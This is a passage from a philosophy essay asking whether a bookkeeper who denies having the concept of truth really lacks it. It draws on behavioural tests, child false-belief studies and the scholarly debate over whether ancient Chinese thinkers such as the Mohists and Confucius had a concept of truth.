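Most logicians would say that Peter and Stephen are wrong. But they learned English as other people did, they can follow any conversation about foxes, and they know that their views are unusual. If someone persuaded Peter that his theory of "every" was mistaken, he would be changing his mind about logic, and nobody would say that he had finally learned what "vixen" means. Williamson concludes that understanding a sentence never requires accepting it, however obvious it seems.

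A defender of the requirement could say that Peter must at least feel tempted to accept the sentence, and that his theory makes him resist. This may be so at first, but after twenty years with the theory he may no longer feel tempted, and he would still understand the word "vixen". Williamson infers from cases like Peter's that understanding a concept gives philosophers almost no knowledge to work with. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* suggests that we should be sceptical about so large a conclusion, but this objection doesn't identify a sentence that Peter would have to accept.

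Williamson's argument gives the nihilist about truth another answer to the objection that she can't mean truth by "true" if she rejects T-In. It also makes it harder to prove that Mara has the concept by pointing to a sentence she accepts. If having the concept doesn't require accepting any particular sentence, then accepting one can't be what gives it to her.

### Whether the denial counts against her

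Newton, the patient with arthritis and Peter each have trouble with a concept, but none of them denies having it. Peter would be annoyed if anyone told him that he didn't understand "vixen". Mara does deny having the concept, so her mistake, if she has made one, is about herself.

We could treat Mara's denial that she has the concept of truth as one more false belief. To believe that she has it, she needs the concept of a concept, but a four-year-old can have the concept of a dog without having the concept of a concept. If Mara can have the concept of truth without believing that she has it, it isn't obvious why believing the opposite should take it away. Peter doesn't need to accept even "Every vixen is a vixen" to have the concepts in it, so Mara can hardly need to accept a disputed claim about her own psychology to have the concept of truth.

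People usually know their own minds better than others do, but this is truer of some things than of others. If Mara says she has a headache, Piet should believe her. If having a concept is a competence, though, her denial that she has one is more like a man's statement that he can't swim. Such statements are usually right, because people remember whether they ever learned, but we wouldn't believe the man if we had just watched him swim fifty metres.

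Mara's denial would count for more if she acted on it, for example by refusing inferences that other people make. Suppose she tells Piet that his estimate was wrong, he replies "so what I said wasn't true", and she answers that she has no opinion about that. One such refusal only slightly weakens the claim that she has the concept, because Piet can still make sense of nearly everything else she says about mistakes. The same applies to Peter, who rejects one sentence about vixens and thinks there are no foxes, but otherwise talks about foxes as we do. If he also said that vixens were male, lived in the sea and had feathers, his listeners would begin to doubt that he was talking about foxes.

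So the denial matters to the extent that it changes the rest of what Mara says and does. If she says her sentence at lunch and then treats invoices and estimates as anyone else would, the denial gives Piet very little reason to think she lacks the concept. He would have more reason if she stopped minding whether her reports fit what had happened, stopped withdrawing the ones that didn't, and no longer seemed to understand why the owner complained. Even then, she might have the concept but have stopped using it.

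### Whether tacit states are concepts at all

A critic can accept that some unconscious ability explains Mara's corrections but deny that it is a concept. Evans himself gives the reason, which Wright illustrates with a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. We might say the rat believes the food is poisonous, but it can only stay away from the food. A person with this belief can act on it in many ways, depending on her other beliefs and what she wants. She can keep the food away from her family, or feed it to them if she hates them. She can eat a little every day to build up resistance, or eat just enough to get out of an appointment.

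Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a language is like the rat's state in this respect. Rosa uses her knowledge of the name "a" only to understand and produce sentences, and she can't combine it with her other beliefs to reach new conclusions. Evans concluded that a speaker needn't have the concepts we use to describe what she tacitly knows. The blog post on his debate with Wright and Davies also argues that such states aren't knowledge at all, since they have nothing to do with a person's reasons. It adds that ordinary speakers who see a formal theory of meaning don't recognize it as something they already knew.

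Wright's own proposal makes the critic's case clearer. Homing pigeons find their way back from places they have never seen. To explain how, we could write a program that computes the direction to fly from what a pigeon can sense, then look for a mechanism in the bird that carries it out. We wouldn't have to suppose that the pigeon knows the principles in the program. Someone could also write a program that produces "right" and "wrong" where Mara would say them. Finding a mechanism in her brain that carries out this program wouldn't by itself show that she had the concept of truth.

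The critic is right that a hidden rule isn't enough. But Evans thought that only some of what a speaker knows about her language is cut off from her other thoughts. Rosa knows in the ordinary way that "Fa" means that John is bald, and she can use this to tell the truth or lie about John, or to keep quiet. Only her knowledge of the sentence's separate parts is tacit in Evans's sense. Mara's case may have the same two levels. The equivalence schema may be a rule she follows without having any thoughts about it, while "Piet was wrong" is a thought she has openly and can use for many purposes. She can tell Piet to spare him a worse surprise later, hide it from the owner to protect Piet, or bring it up when they are both asking for a pay rise.

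Saying that Mara has an implicit concept of truth but no explicit one would settle her disagreement with Piet only if the implicit concept were more than a rule like those of grammar, which the critic doubts. One reader suggests a similar distinction for intentional action in the discussion of *Two Kinds of Concept*, a post on a philosophy blog. People may have both an implicit and an explicit concept of intentional action, which would help to explain why it is so hard to define. If the same is true of truth, Mara's sentence could be correct about the explicit concept and Piet could be correct about the implicit one.

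Suppose Mara remembers that three of Piet's last four estimates were wrong, has forgotten what they were about, and decides to ask someone else next time. Her thought changes what she does, but she has no bills or prices in mind from which the critic could rebuild it. So the critic cannot reply that her thoughts about Piet are really about a heating bill.

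## Behaviour that would show a speaker uses truth

Simpler notions could explain much of what Mara did that afternoon, so it may not prove that she uses the concept of truth. To rule them out, Piet needs cases in which a speaker who uses truth would behave differently from one who uses only approval, agreement, sincerity, justification or usefulness. Some kinds of behaviour rule out more of these alternatives than others.

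### Asserting, agreeing and correcting

Asserting something is the weakest sign. When Mara says that the firm delivered twelve chairs, she may only be voicing a sincere opinion, as Price's Mo'ans do. Her own present claims can't show whether she uses truth or only sincerity, because she takes whatever she sincerely says to be true. The difference shows when somebody tells a lie that happens to be right. Suppose the driver wants to go home early and tells the owner that the last customer has cancelled. He has made this up, but the customer really did cancel an hour ago. If Mara judges claims only by sincerity, she can say only that the driver lied, whereas if she uses truth, she can add that what he said was right.

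Agreeing is slightly better evidence. When Piet reads out the heating bill and Mara says "that's right", she can't be expressing approval, because she hates the bill. But she may mean only "I think so too". To rule this out, Piet could look for cases in which she says "right" without agreeing. For example, she might have told him before the bill came, "If your estimate is right, we can afford the new saw." She could have said "if the bill stays under 4,500 euros" instead, though, so the remark doesn't yet show that she needs the concept of truth.

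The main rival explanation for Mara's corrections is usefulness, and Piet can test it with a false figure that works better than the correct one. Suppose the firm delivered twelve chairs, but the customer has miscounted and is happy to pay for fourteen, nobody will ever check, and the firm needs the money. If Mara still changes the figure to twelve, she isn't doing it for the firm's benefit. If she leaves it at fourteen, Piet can't conclude that she lacks the concept of truth, since a person who pads an invoice on purpose knows that the figure is false. He would learn more by asking what she thinks of the figure than by watching whether she changes it. If she says "It's wrong, but leave it", she is distinguishing being wrong from not working. If she says that fourteen is the right number of chairs delivered because it gets the firm paid, her description of herself at lunch begins to look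 accurate.

Very young children correct people too. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* cites work in which two-year-olds objected to the claim that Peter was eating the cake when he was eating a carrot, though they had nothing obvious to gain by objecting. According to *Epistemology for Beginners* (Mascaro and Morin, 2015), by age three children are more likely to protest at a speaker who says something false than at one who gives an order that nobody obeys. If Peter eats a carrot, his action fails to match both the order "Peter, eat the cake" and the claim "Peter is eating the cake", but only the speaker who made the claim is mistaken. So the children aren't just reacting to the mismatch.

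A child might still treat a false statement as useless rather than false. Vervet and rhesus monkeys respond less to the calls of an animal that has repeatedly misled them. Mascaro and Morin point out that a monkey can do this by learning which callers to ignore, without thinking that any call was false.

### Withdrawing a claim

Mara withdraws only some of the statements she would no longer make. At nine o'clock she tells the owner that Piet is in the workshop, and at ten Piet goes out to buy timber. She wouldn't repeat the sentence now, but she has nothing to take back, because he was in the workshop when she said it. She did have something to take back in her report about the supplier, because the firm hadn't paid him when she said it had. She decides what to withdraw by comparing what she said with how things were at the time.

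She might also be keeping track of her reasons. Suppose she sees a payment on the screen and tells the owner that the firm has paid the supplier, then notices that she was looking at last year's account. On her way to his office, the bank rings to confirm that this year's payment has gone through too. She might tell him, "I had no business saying that, but I was right." She is admitting that she lacked good reasons when she spoke, so "right" can't mean that she had them. Rorty could reply that it means she has good reasons now, and this example doesn't prove him wrong.

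Lightbody suggests another explanation in *Letting the Truth Out*. He thinks Price confused truth, the goal of inquiry, with truthfulness, and that truthfulness is the real third norm of assertion. A commitment to truthfulness would explain why Mara goes back to the owner even when he has forgotten the matter. But it doesn't explain what she said to Piet, whose estimate was honest and careful. And a person committed to telling the truth presumably has some idea of what truth is.

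### Endorsing a report she hasn't read

The firm's accountant sends the owner a forty-page report. Mara hasn't read it, but she has worked with the accountant for ten years and tells him, "Everything in it is right." This is a blind endorsement, meaning that she accepts what the report says without knowing what that is. We can write her thought without any truth term:

For every p, if she said that p, then p.

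"She" is the accountant, and p stands for a whole statement, as it does in the equivalence schema. One instance is "if she said that the firm has two vans, then the firm has two vans". Ordinary English has no convenient way to say this about every statement at once. "Everything she said" isn't a sentence, so we have to add something like "is right" or "is true".

Mara can't replace this thought with a list of agreements. She doesn't know what to put on the list, and even a complete one wouldn't be enough. It might begin "The firm has two vans, the stock is worth 31,000 euros, the firm owes 4,000 euros in tax". She could agree with every item and have no opinion about the report, because the items are only about vans, stock and tax. She would have to add that the accountant said these things and nothing else. But "she said nothing else" is a generalization about everything the accountant said,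 and the list was meant to avoid such generalizations.

Mara also couldn't learn anything from the list. If she accepts the general claim and then reads on page 12 that a customer still owes 800 euros, she can conclude that he owes 800 euros. To put this on a list, she would already have had to accept it. And if the accountant had valued the stock at 29,000 euros, the general claim would have covered that figure, while her list would still contain 31,000.

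Paul Horwich, a leading deflationist, thinks this is the main purpose of both the word "true" and the concept. They let us think and say things that our limited minds otherwise couldn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that having the concept requires being disposed to accept any instance of the equivalence schema without needing evidence for it.

A simpler explanation is that Mara may just have a habit of believing whatever the accountant tells her. Suppose she notices that the report gives one value for the stock on page 5 and another on page 30. A habit of trust would incline her to believe both figures. If she has the general thought, she can see that at least one of them is wrong, and so that not everything in the report is right, before she knows which figure to reject. Hoping also separates the general thought from trust. The encyclopedia gives the example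 of hoping that a scientist's optimistic climate predictions turn out to be true. Somebody could hope this while doubting every prediction, so her hope can't consist in trusting the scientist or agreeing with him.

If Mara can think "for every p, if she said that p, then p", she can also think "for some p, she said that p, and p", which is close to the way Künne and Liggins explain truth. She would then have the concept of truth, even if she didn't call it that. This would be a reply to a critic who pointed out that the first formula doesn't mention truth and suggested that it may be all she needs. She could still be like Price's Mo'ans, who may use "true" for blind endorsement without having the third norm.

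### Calling a careful claim wrong

Mara praised the care Piet had taken with his estimate, so when she called it wrong, she wasn't accusing him of being insincere or having poor grounds for it. She may still have meant that the estimate didn't work, or that the evidence no longer supported it.

We can test the first reading with an inaccurate estimate that turns out to be useful. Suppose the owner relied on Piet's figure and bought a second-hand saw, which he wouldn't have done if he had expected a bill of 5,100 euros. The saw brought in an order worth far more than the extra heating cost, so Piet's estimate worked better than an accurate one would have. If Mara says that the estimate was wrong, luckily for the firm, she can't mean by "wrong" that it didn't work. She could reply that calling such estimates wrong works in the long run, so she is still going by what works. That might explain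 why she has the habit, but to apply it she has to compare the estimate with the bill. Asking what the estimate led to would give her a different answer.

In *Recognizing 'Truth' in Chinese Philosophy*, Brons (2016) uses the equivalence schema to distinguish words for truth from words for nearby notions such as justification, since only words for truth fit it. Piet could apply this to Mara's word "right". If he tells her that his brother's estimate of a bill was right, she will conclude that the bill came to what his brother said, but she won't if he tells her only that the estimate was well supported. Her "right" therefore behaves like "true".

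This doesn't rule out Rorty's account, on which she means that the estimate has support from people who know more. To test that account, we need a case in which the evidence never arrives. Suppose a fire destroyed the firm's records for 1987 and everybody who worked there that year has died. The owner's father said the firm made a profit that year, and his uncle said it didn't. The surviving evidence is evenly balanced, and nobody will ever find more. If Mara thinks one of the two men was wrong, she can't mean that some later audience will have reason to reject what he said.

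Rorty might call this an idle thought because it makes no difference to what she does. It does make very little difference, but that means usefulness can't explain the thought. He might instead say that she is imagining the verdict of somebody who had seen the lost books. But she would care about that verdict only because the books recorded whether the firm made a profit.

### Attributing false beliefs

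Mara went back to the owner because he now believed that the firm had paid the supplier. She knew it hadn't, but she could predict that he would say it had if the supplier rang. To do this, she had to distinguish what he believed from what had happened. Nagel (2017), in *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution*, argues that the important contrast is between states like knowing, which can link a person only to truths, and states like thinking, which can link a person to truths or falsehoods. If Nagel is right, Piet can also learn something from cases where Mara says "the owner thinks the firm has paid" before she knows whether it has.

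Psychologists have tested children for this ability since the early 1980s. In the test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves. His mother moves it to another cupboard while he is away, and the children have to point to where he will look for it. Children usually pass at four or five. Younger children tend to point to where the chocolate really is.

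A simpler explanation is that a child tracks only whether somebody knows something. If she thinks Maxi doesn't know where the chocolate is, she has no reason to expect him at the first cupboard. But if she also assumes that people who don't know go to the wrong place, she will point to the first cupboard without attributing any belief to him. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) raise a similar worry about tasks for infants and toddlers, some of which a child could pass by tracking only knowledge and ignorance.

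These tasks measure where children look, without asking them questions. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) review the early ones. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed fifteen-month-olds an actor who put a toy in one of two coloured boxes. The toy then moved to the other box when she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer if she reached for the box that now held the toy, as though they had expected her to act on her outdated belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2018 count of over 30 such reports, using 11 methods, on children between six months and three years old.

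Other researchers later failed to replicate some of the findings, and Kaltefleiter (2022) writes that this started a debate about whether children under four have even an implicit understanding of false beliefs. In a preprint from many laboratories, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test. They recorded whether people's eyes moved ahead of an agent's action differently depending on whether the agent knew the relevant facts. The 703 adults made this distinction, but the 521 toddlers, aged between 18 and 27 months, didn't make it in the way the researchers had predicted. The study didn't test false beliefs, and the toddlers may have understood more than their eye movements showed. Still, it makes the earlier infant studies a weak basis for any conclusion about truth.

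### Three-year-olds and the mistaken puppet

Mascaro and Morin argue that a child can pass the Maxi task without judging that Maxi's belief is false, because she can predict where he will go from what he believes and wants. They therefore designed a game that children could win only by using the information that a claim was false.

The experimenter pretended to hide a coin in one of two boxes while the child faced away. A puppet patted a box and said, for example, that the coin was in the white one. The experimenter then said that this wasn't true and asked the child where the coin was. A child who took the puppet's statement to be false should choose the box the puppet hadn't named, while a child who took it to be merely useless had no reason to prefer either box.

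Thirteen two-year-olds played first. When the experimenter told them that the coin was *not* in a certain box, eleven chose the other box. But when the puppet named a box and the experimenter said that wasn't true, ten of them followed the puppet. They may not have known the word "true". Of 32 three-year-olds who heard the experimenter say the puppet's claim wasn't true, 23 chose the other box. Of the 17 who also played a version in which the experimenter confirmed what the puppet said, 16 followed the puppet. Only five of the 32 passed a standard false-belief task, in which a box for sweets turns out to contain pencils.

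In these versions the experimenter repeated the puppet's claim and denied it, so a child might have ignored the puppet and listened only to him. With another group of 18 three-year-olds, he said only that the puppet was "mistaken", so the children had to work out from the puppet's claim what it was mistaken about. They found the right box in 86% of trials when the puppet had said where the coin was, and in 75% when the experimenter had only reported what the puppet believed. On standard false-belief tasks, the same children answered correctly 22% of the time.

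Mascaro and Morin also worried that a child might take "mistaken" to mean that the puppet had failed to get the coin. Mara raises the same worry when she glosses "wrong" as "that didn't work". They repeated the experiment with puppets that never reached for a box, and the children did just as well.

In a harder story told to four- and five-year-olds, a frog believed that the coin was in the red box, an elephant thought that the frog was mistaken, and the experimenter said that the elephant was mistaken. The 26 four-year-olds correctly chose the red box in 73% of trials and the 12 five-year-olds in 96%. Mascaro and Morin conclude that these children understand that denying a denial affirms the original claim. This may overestimate the children, because a child could also get the right answer by ignoring the elephant and believing the frog.

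The groups were small, and with only two boxes a child might take "mistaken" to mean "the other one". A third box would help rule this out, because a child who understands the word should then know only that the coin is in one of the other two boxes. But the results still make it hard to claim that three-year-olds have no idea what it is for somebody to be wrong.

This is surprising, because three-year-olds will keep trusting a person who misleads them for up to ten trials in a row. In the "mistaken" game, they also remembered the box the puppet had touched much better than the box it had said held the coin. Mascaro and Morin suggest that young children are very trusting and often fail to use an idea of falsity that they already have. If so, a speaker can have the concept of truth and still fail a test for it.

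### Truth, or just a grasp of how things are

One could argue that children who pass false-belief tasks have the concept of truth. If they can attribute false beliefs, they must have the concept of falsity, and if they have that, they very probably have the concept of truth too. This would support Asay's claim that truth is among our most basic concepts, though his opponents can object to each step.

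Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly describe a *minimal theory of mind* that would let an infant, a chimpanzee or a busy adult track what others believe without thinking of anything *as* a belief. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, think that infants have unconscious knowledge of certain social regularities. One such regularity might be that people look for a thing where they last saw it, which is enough to predict where Maxi goes. On their view, a child who passes the standard test at about four has begun to deliberately consider Maxi's point of view.

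Tyler Burge thinks young children attribute inner states that normally carry information about the surroundings and sometimes fail to match them. A slug has such a state when it registers a lettuce leaf, and Burge doesn't count that as a belief that could be true or false. Peter Carruthers accepts that infants represent beliefs, but argues that they could do so without an explicit concept of truth that they can separate from the idea of a particular belief and use elsewhere. If he is right, some tasks may need that concept and others may not. In one study, eighteen-month-olds saw an adult struggling to open the wrong box and fetched him the toy from the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this kind of helping may require the concept of truth, even if predicting where someone with a false belief will look doesn't.

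Brons thinks we don't need false-belief tasks. Virtually all children start to pretend before they are two, and they can tell what they are pretending from what is real. He thinks having the concept of truth consists in this ability. Mascaro and Morin mention a 21-month-old girl who pointed at a cup of milk, said "Beer!", laughed, and added "Beer no!" She obviously knew what was in the cup. But she could know this, and enjoy calling it something else, without realising that anybody might really take the milk for beer. If having the concept of truth includes understanding that people make mistakes, as Davidson thought, pretending isn't enough.

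The puppet game is better evidence than either pretending or the Maxi task because the child doesn't know where the coin is. In the Maxi task, she knows both Maxi's belief and the fact, so a critic can say that she compares the two without thinking about truth. In the puppet game, she hears a claim, learns that it is mistaken, and then works out the fact. Her knowledge of the facts can't explain this on its own, because she is still trying to find out where the coin is. The critic can still say that she takes "mistaken" to mean just "not there". To answer this objection, we would need to see her use the word about claims on many subjects, or about claims whose content she doesn't know.

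### The verdict on Mara

Applied to what we know of Mara, the tests give these results:

| Behaviour | Simpler rival | What it tells us about Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting | Sincerity | Very little, since a Mo'an could sincerely say that the firm delivered twelve chairs. |
| Agreeing | Approval or agreement | She accepts figures she dislikes, which rules out approval but leaves "I think so too". |
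| Correcting | Usefulness | The wrong invoice would have brought a complaint, so usefulness explains the correction. |
| Retracting | A change of opinion or usefulness | She took back what she had said about the past, but the error also threatened the next delivery. |
| Generalising blindly | Trust or agreement | When the columns don't add up, she thinks some entry is wrong without having one in mind to disagree with. |
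| Calling a careful claim wrong | Justification or usefulness | She praised Piet's care, so "wrong" didn't mean "careless", but it could mean "unsupported now" or "costly". |
| Attributing a false belief | Ignorance | She knew which false opinion the owner held, because she had given it to him. |

Mara probably uses the concept of truth, and the best evidence is her thought that some entry in the ledger must be wrong. She has no replacement figure in mind, so she isn't simply comparing somebody's opinion with her own. She could still mean only that the entry didn't work, because columns that don't add up are a nuisance. To test this, Piet could show her two entries in a closed account, one 50 euros too high and the other 50 euros too low. The errors cancel out, so the total is correct. Nobody has complained, and nobody will ever use the entries again. If Mara looks at the receipts and says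 that both entries are wrong, she can't mean only that they didn't work.

Her denial would be much more credible if she said that the total was fine, so neither entry was wrong; that Piet's estimate was right because it led to a profitable saw; and that once the evidence about 1987 had run out, the two brothers had nothing left to be wrong about. It would be more credible still if she could discuss the accountant's report item by item but could not make sense of the claim that everything in it was right. Piet could explain away any one of these answers, since any tired bookkeeper might call two harmless entries "fine" in order to go home. But if she gave all of these answers consistently, he would have to take her denial at lunch seriously.

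Even these answers would support only the claim that she doesn't use the concept. To find out whether she lacks it, Piet could ask her to predict what the owner will say about the same cases. If she predicts that he will call both entries wrong, and the estimate wrong despite the saw, and also predicts his verdicts correctly in new cases, she understands the distinction he is making. Her stronger claim, that she has no concept of truth, would be supported only if she kept predicting his verdicts incorrectly whenever a false claim had worked.

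## Whether ancient Chinese philosophers had a concept of truth

Piet can keep testing Mara, but scholars of ancient Chinese philosophy have only texts to go by. Since the 1980s they have argued about whether the ancient Chinese philosophers had a concept of truth. Chad Hansen, a modern interpreter, denied that they had one, though the philosophers themselves never did.

### What Hansen claimed

In 1969 Donald Munro suggested that early Chinese thinkers seldom asked whether a belief was true in the Greek sense, and cared more about how holding it would affect people's behavior. Hansen went further in *Chinese Language, Chinese Philosophy, and "Truth"* (1985). His thesis, quoted in the blog post *Truth and Early Chinese Thought*, begins with the claim that classical Chinese philosophers "had no concept of truth at all". But he immediately added that it did matter to the Chinese whether a doctrine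 was true, and that they generally adopted true propositions and rejected false ones. He wrote that they did not "use a concept of truth" when they philosophized about what they were doing.

Fraser, in *Truth in Pre-Han Thought*, reports three reasons that Hansen gave for this (the Han dynasty began in 202 BCE):

1. Early Chinese theories of language were about using words properly and about how words guide action. They weren't about whether descriptions of the world are true.
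2. These theories dealt with names, meaning single words, and paid little or no attention to sentences or statements, which are what philosophers usually call true or false.
3. To judge an utterance, Chinese thinkers mainly asked whether it was *ke*, which means permissible or acceptable. Hansen took this to be a question about what one may say.

The blog post points out that the first two reasons are independent, and that the second does most to support the radical conclusion. A philosopher may judge claims by their practical effects and still know what truth is. But if only sentences can be true, and a philosopher never thinks about sentences, he can't be thinking about truth.

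Fraser replies that we call assertions true or false, and that a person can assert something with a single word. If two people look at an animal and one says "ox" while the other says "non-ox", the first has claimed that the animal is an ox and the second has denied it. They can disagree, and one of them can be right, without either having a theory of sentences.

Hansen also had an unusual idea of what a concept is. Brons quotes him as holding that "a concept is a role in a theory," and objects that by this standard almost nobody has a concept of truth, because only a few philosophers have a theory of it. Even Aristotle might not have had one, since his statement that it is true to say of what is that it is explains the word but is hardly a theory. Mara would be right about herself by this standard, but so would Piet and the owner if they said the same thing.

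### The three standards of the Mohists

Much of the debate has been about the Mohists, who followed the teacher Mozi and criticised the Confucians. They proposed three standards for judging a doctrine: whether it agrees with the deeds of the ancient sage kings, whether it agrees with what people have seen and heard, and whether acting on it benefits the state and the people.

The Mohists used these standards against the doctrine of fate, roughly the view that what people do makes little difference to how things turn out. They argued that the wisest people of the past never endorsed the doctrine, that nobody has ever seen or heard fate, and that believing in it makes people lazy (Van Norden 2016, *Van Norden Reviews McLeod, Theories of Truth in Chinese Philosophy*).

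Van Norden describes two readings of these standards. On the older reading, the standards are ways of finding out what is true, and the Mohists conclude that the doctrine of fate is false. Hu Shih defended a view like this in 1922, arguing that the appeal to the sage kings is an appeal to experience, since history shows which policies and beliefs turned out well. On the other reading, the standards are for choosing which doctrines to assert and live by, whether or not those doctrines are true. The Mohists would then be saying only that nobody should assert that there is fate.

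The argument about fate doesn't settle which reading is correct, because all three standards lead to the same conclusion. The standards also depend on one another, as the blog post notes. A farmer who believes in fate and stops weeding will lose his crop only if weeding makes a difference, which the fatalist denies. So when the Mohists warn that fatalism has bad effects, they already assume it is false.

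To separate the two readings, we need a case in which a belief is useful but mistaken, as we did with Mara's invoice. The blog post cites one passage where the Mohists admit that a view might be beneficial but wrong, and its author knows of no other. In it, they say that even if the spirits of the ancestors don't exist, the offerings and banquets in their honour are worthwhile because they bring families and neighbours together. The Mohists believed in spirits and were only supposing, for the sake of argument, that there are none. But they could suppose it, and they saw that the benefit of the banquets wouldn't settle whether the spirits existed.

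This passage is a problem for a third reading, suggested by Alexus McLeod. He thinks the Mohists may have had a pragmatic theory of truth, on which a statement is true if it meets the best standards for asserting it. Van Norden objects that the banquets have excellent results even if the belief behind them is mistaken. He adds that McLeod could reply that a statement has to meet all three standards to be true, while meeting one is enough to justify keeping up a custom. This would make the theory consistent with the passage, but the Mohists would still be distinguishing a worthwhile custom from a true belief.

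Hansen could accept all this. The Mohists say "even if the spirits do not exist", which is a remark about spirits and doesn't mention the truth of any claim. He already granted that Chinese thinkers responded to how things are, so he can treat this as another example.

Brons thinks the three standards concern justification. He says it is hard to believe that Mozi thought the deeds of dead kings could *make* a statement true, but easy to believe that he thought they gave people a reason to accept it. This seems the most natural reading, and it means the standards aren't good evidence for either side. A magistrate may give his clerks a list of what to check before they believe a witness. The list doesn't define truth, but nobody would conclude from this that the magistrate lacks a concept of it.

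### The word that fits

Better evidence comes from the Later Mohists, whose writings on language and logic are part of the same book. They discuss disputes in which one person calls an animal "ox" and another calls it "non-ox". Exactly one of these words must *dang*, or fit, the animal, and the speaker whose word fits wins. Whether a word fits depends only on what the animal is, not on morality or politeness. Fraser concludes that *dang* is practically equivalent to "true" here.

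Hansen had noticed this use of *dang* but thought it meant that a word is "appropriately predicable of" a thing. Fraser, following Dan Robins, sees no difference between this and truth. If it is appropriate to call an animal an ox just when it is an ox, then the appropriateness depends on the animal, as truth does. Hansen could reply that the Mohists *thought of* this as a matter of proper usage. That may be so, but a person who thinks proper usage requires calling all and only oxen "oxen" is himself connecting usage to the facts.

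The Later Mohists also used *dang* to judge whole statements. They rejected the claim that nobody ever wins a dispute, saying that it doesn't *dang*. They also argued against the claim that all language is perverse, meaning that none of it is *ke*. If that claim is *ke*, then some language is *ke*, and the claim is wrong. If it isn't *ke*, it would be foolish to take it as fitting. The argument works as well as it would with "acceptable" in English, and it has nothing to do with manners or practical benefit.

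This weakens Hansen's third reason. Fraser argues that in these writings a statement is *ke* if it breaks no rule of logic or meaning, so that it could be correct. When "ox" and "non-ox" are applied to the same animal, at least one must be *ke*. A statement must be *ke* to fit, but it can probably be *ke* without fitting. For example, "the animal in the shed is an ox" breaks no rule of logic or meaning even if the animal is a horse. The Mohists could therefore ask both whether a statement was *ke* and whether it fitted.

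Fraser also mentions work by Robins and Frank Saunders on how the Later Mohists dealt with odd uses of words, such as calling dogs "cranes" or using "Crane" as somebody's name. The Mohists distinguished what a word normally refers to from what a speaker uses it for on a particular occasion. This distinction is hard to reconcile with the idea that they thought about language only as a way of guiding conduct.

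But the evidence is limited. Outside these writings, *dang* seldom clearly means "true", and often describes fitting conduct or a well-chosen expression. The Later Mohists were also specialists in logic, so we may not be able to infer much about anyone else from how they used the word.

### What truth talk does

A person can have a concept without a word for it, so it is too strict to require that a text contain the word before crediting its author with the concept. The blog post *The Lexical Fallacy* quotes Henry Rosemont defending this requirement, which Bryan Van Norden considers a fallacy. Without it, we still need to decide what counts as evidence that an author had the concept.

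Asay and Saunders (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to Truth and Chinese Philosophy*, propose looking for what people do with "true". They take their examples from Lewis Carroll's Alice books, because ordinary characters use the word there without any theory in mind, and they find four jobs:

- **Referring back.** After imagining that the trees come to life and dance, Alice says "I do so wish it was true!" and doesn't have to describe the dance again.
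- **Endorsing or rejecting.** Alice says that a flamingo might bite, and the Duchess answers "Very true".
- **Generalising.** The Red Queen tells Alice always to speak the truth, which covers everything Alice might ever say.
- **Moving between words and the world.** Someone who learns that the sentence on the board is true, and that the sentence is "Tigers tickle terribly", can conclude that tigers tickle terribly.

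Asay and Saunders claim that anybody who uses an expression to do these things has the concept of truth. They don't claim that a person without such an expression lacks the concept, so philosophers who disagree about that can still use the method. Using it involves reading conversations and stories as well as theories of language. This is sensible, because someone who had only Mara's ledgers would find corrected figures but no truth terms, even though she told Piet in conversation that he was wrong.

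Asay and Saunders find several expressions in the Chinese texts that sometimes serve these functions, including *ran* ("so"), *ke*, and *you zhi* ("it happened"). Each also has other uses, but this isn't a serious objection because "true" does too, as in "a true friend". Having several such expressions doesn't imply having several concepts of truth, since English speakers can say "that's true", "that's so" or "that's the case" and mean the same thing.

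Their examples vary in strength. In the *Analects*, a collection of Confucius's sayings and conversations, a student called Yong corrects Confucius about a man's suitability for office, and Confucius replies that Yong's words are *ran*. The word refers back to what Yong said and endorses it, but a defender of Hansen could take the endorsement as praise for good advice. The sinologist A. C. Graham thought that any language must let people assent to "Dinner is on the table" if and only if dinner is on the table. Fraser objects, similarly, that a guest might also assent to be polite.

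Plain questions about the past are better evidence. Someone asks the Confucian philosopher Mencius whether the duke of Zhou sent Guan Shu to supervise the state of Yin, and whether Guan Shu then rebelled. Mencius answers "*ran*", without approving of the rebellion or recommending one. Brons worries that *ran* may mean only "yes" here, in which case it wouldn't describe a proposition. But Mencius answers another question with "No, not *ran*", and "No, not yes" would make little sense. Brons concludes that *ran* almost certainly means "true" in some passages, though he warns that the texts almost never say that a sentence is equivalent to the claim that it is *ran*.

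Asay and Saunders also discuss a conversation in which Confucius asks a student named Ci whether he thinks Confucius understands things by studying many of them. Ci says "*ran*", confirming that he does, and then asks "Is it *fei*?", where *fei* means "wrong" or "not so". Confucius says that it is, because a single thread runs through everything he knows. Ci is asking whether his belief is mistaken, not whether he holds it, since he has just said that he does. His question also has nothing to do with whether the belief is useful or polite. Asking whether a belief one holds is mistaken comes close to what Davidson thought the concept of truth consists in.

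Brons quotes a passage from the *Han Feizi*, a book of political philosophy, that is hard to reconcile with the view that *ran* and *fei* express only agreement and disagreement. According to the passage, if something is not *ran* and ten people say it, there is still doubt; if a hundred people say it, it passes for *ran*; and if a thousand say it, nobody can reject it. The writer obviously thinks that a thousand people can agree on something that isn't so. The passage doesn't rule out reading *ran* as "justified", which Brons admits is a possible translation, because an unjustified claim can also come to seem justified through repetition. But he thinks that nobody without the concept of truth could have written the passage, whichever translation is right.

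There is less evidence for generalising than for the other uses of a concept of truth. According to Asay and Saunders, when Confucius calls Yong's words *ran*, he implies that whatever Yong said is so. But Confucius had just heard what Yong said, and Asay and Saunders grant that he was talking only about that conversation. Mozi complains that the gentlemen of the world think his words are not *ran*. This covers many claims at once, but the gentlemen had presumably heard them. Neither case is a blind endorsement like Mara's of the accountant's report, so someone who accepts only blind endorsements as proof could remain unconvinced.

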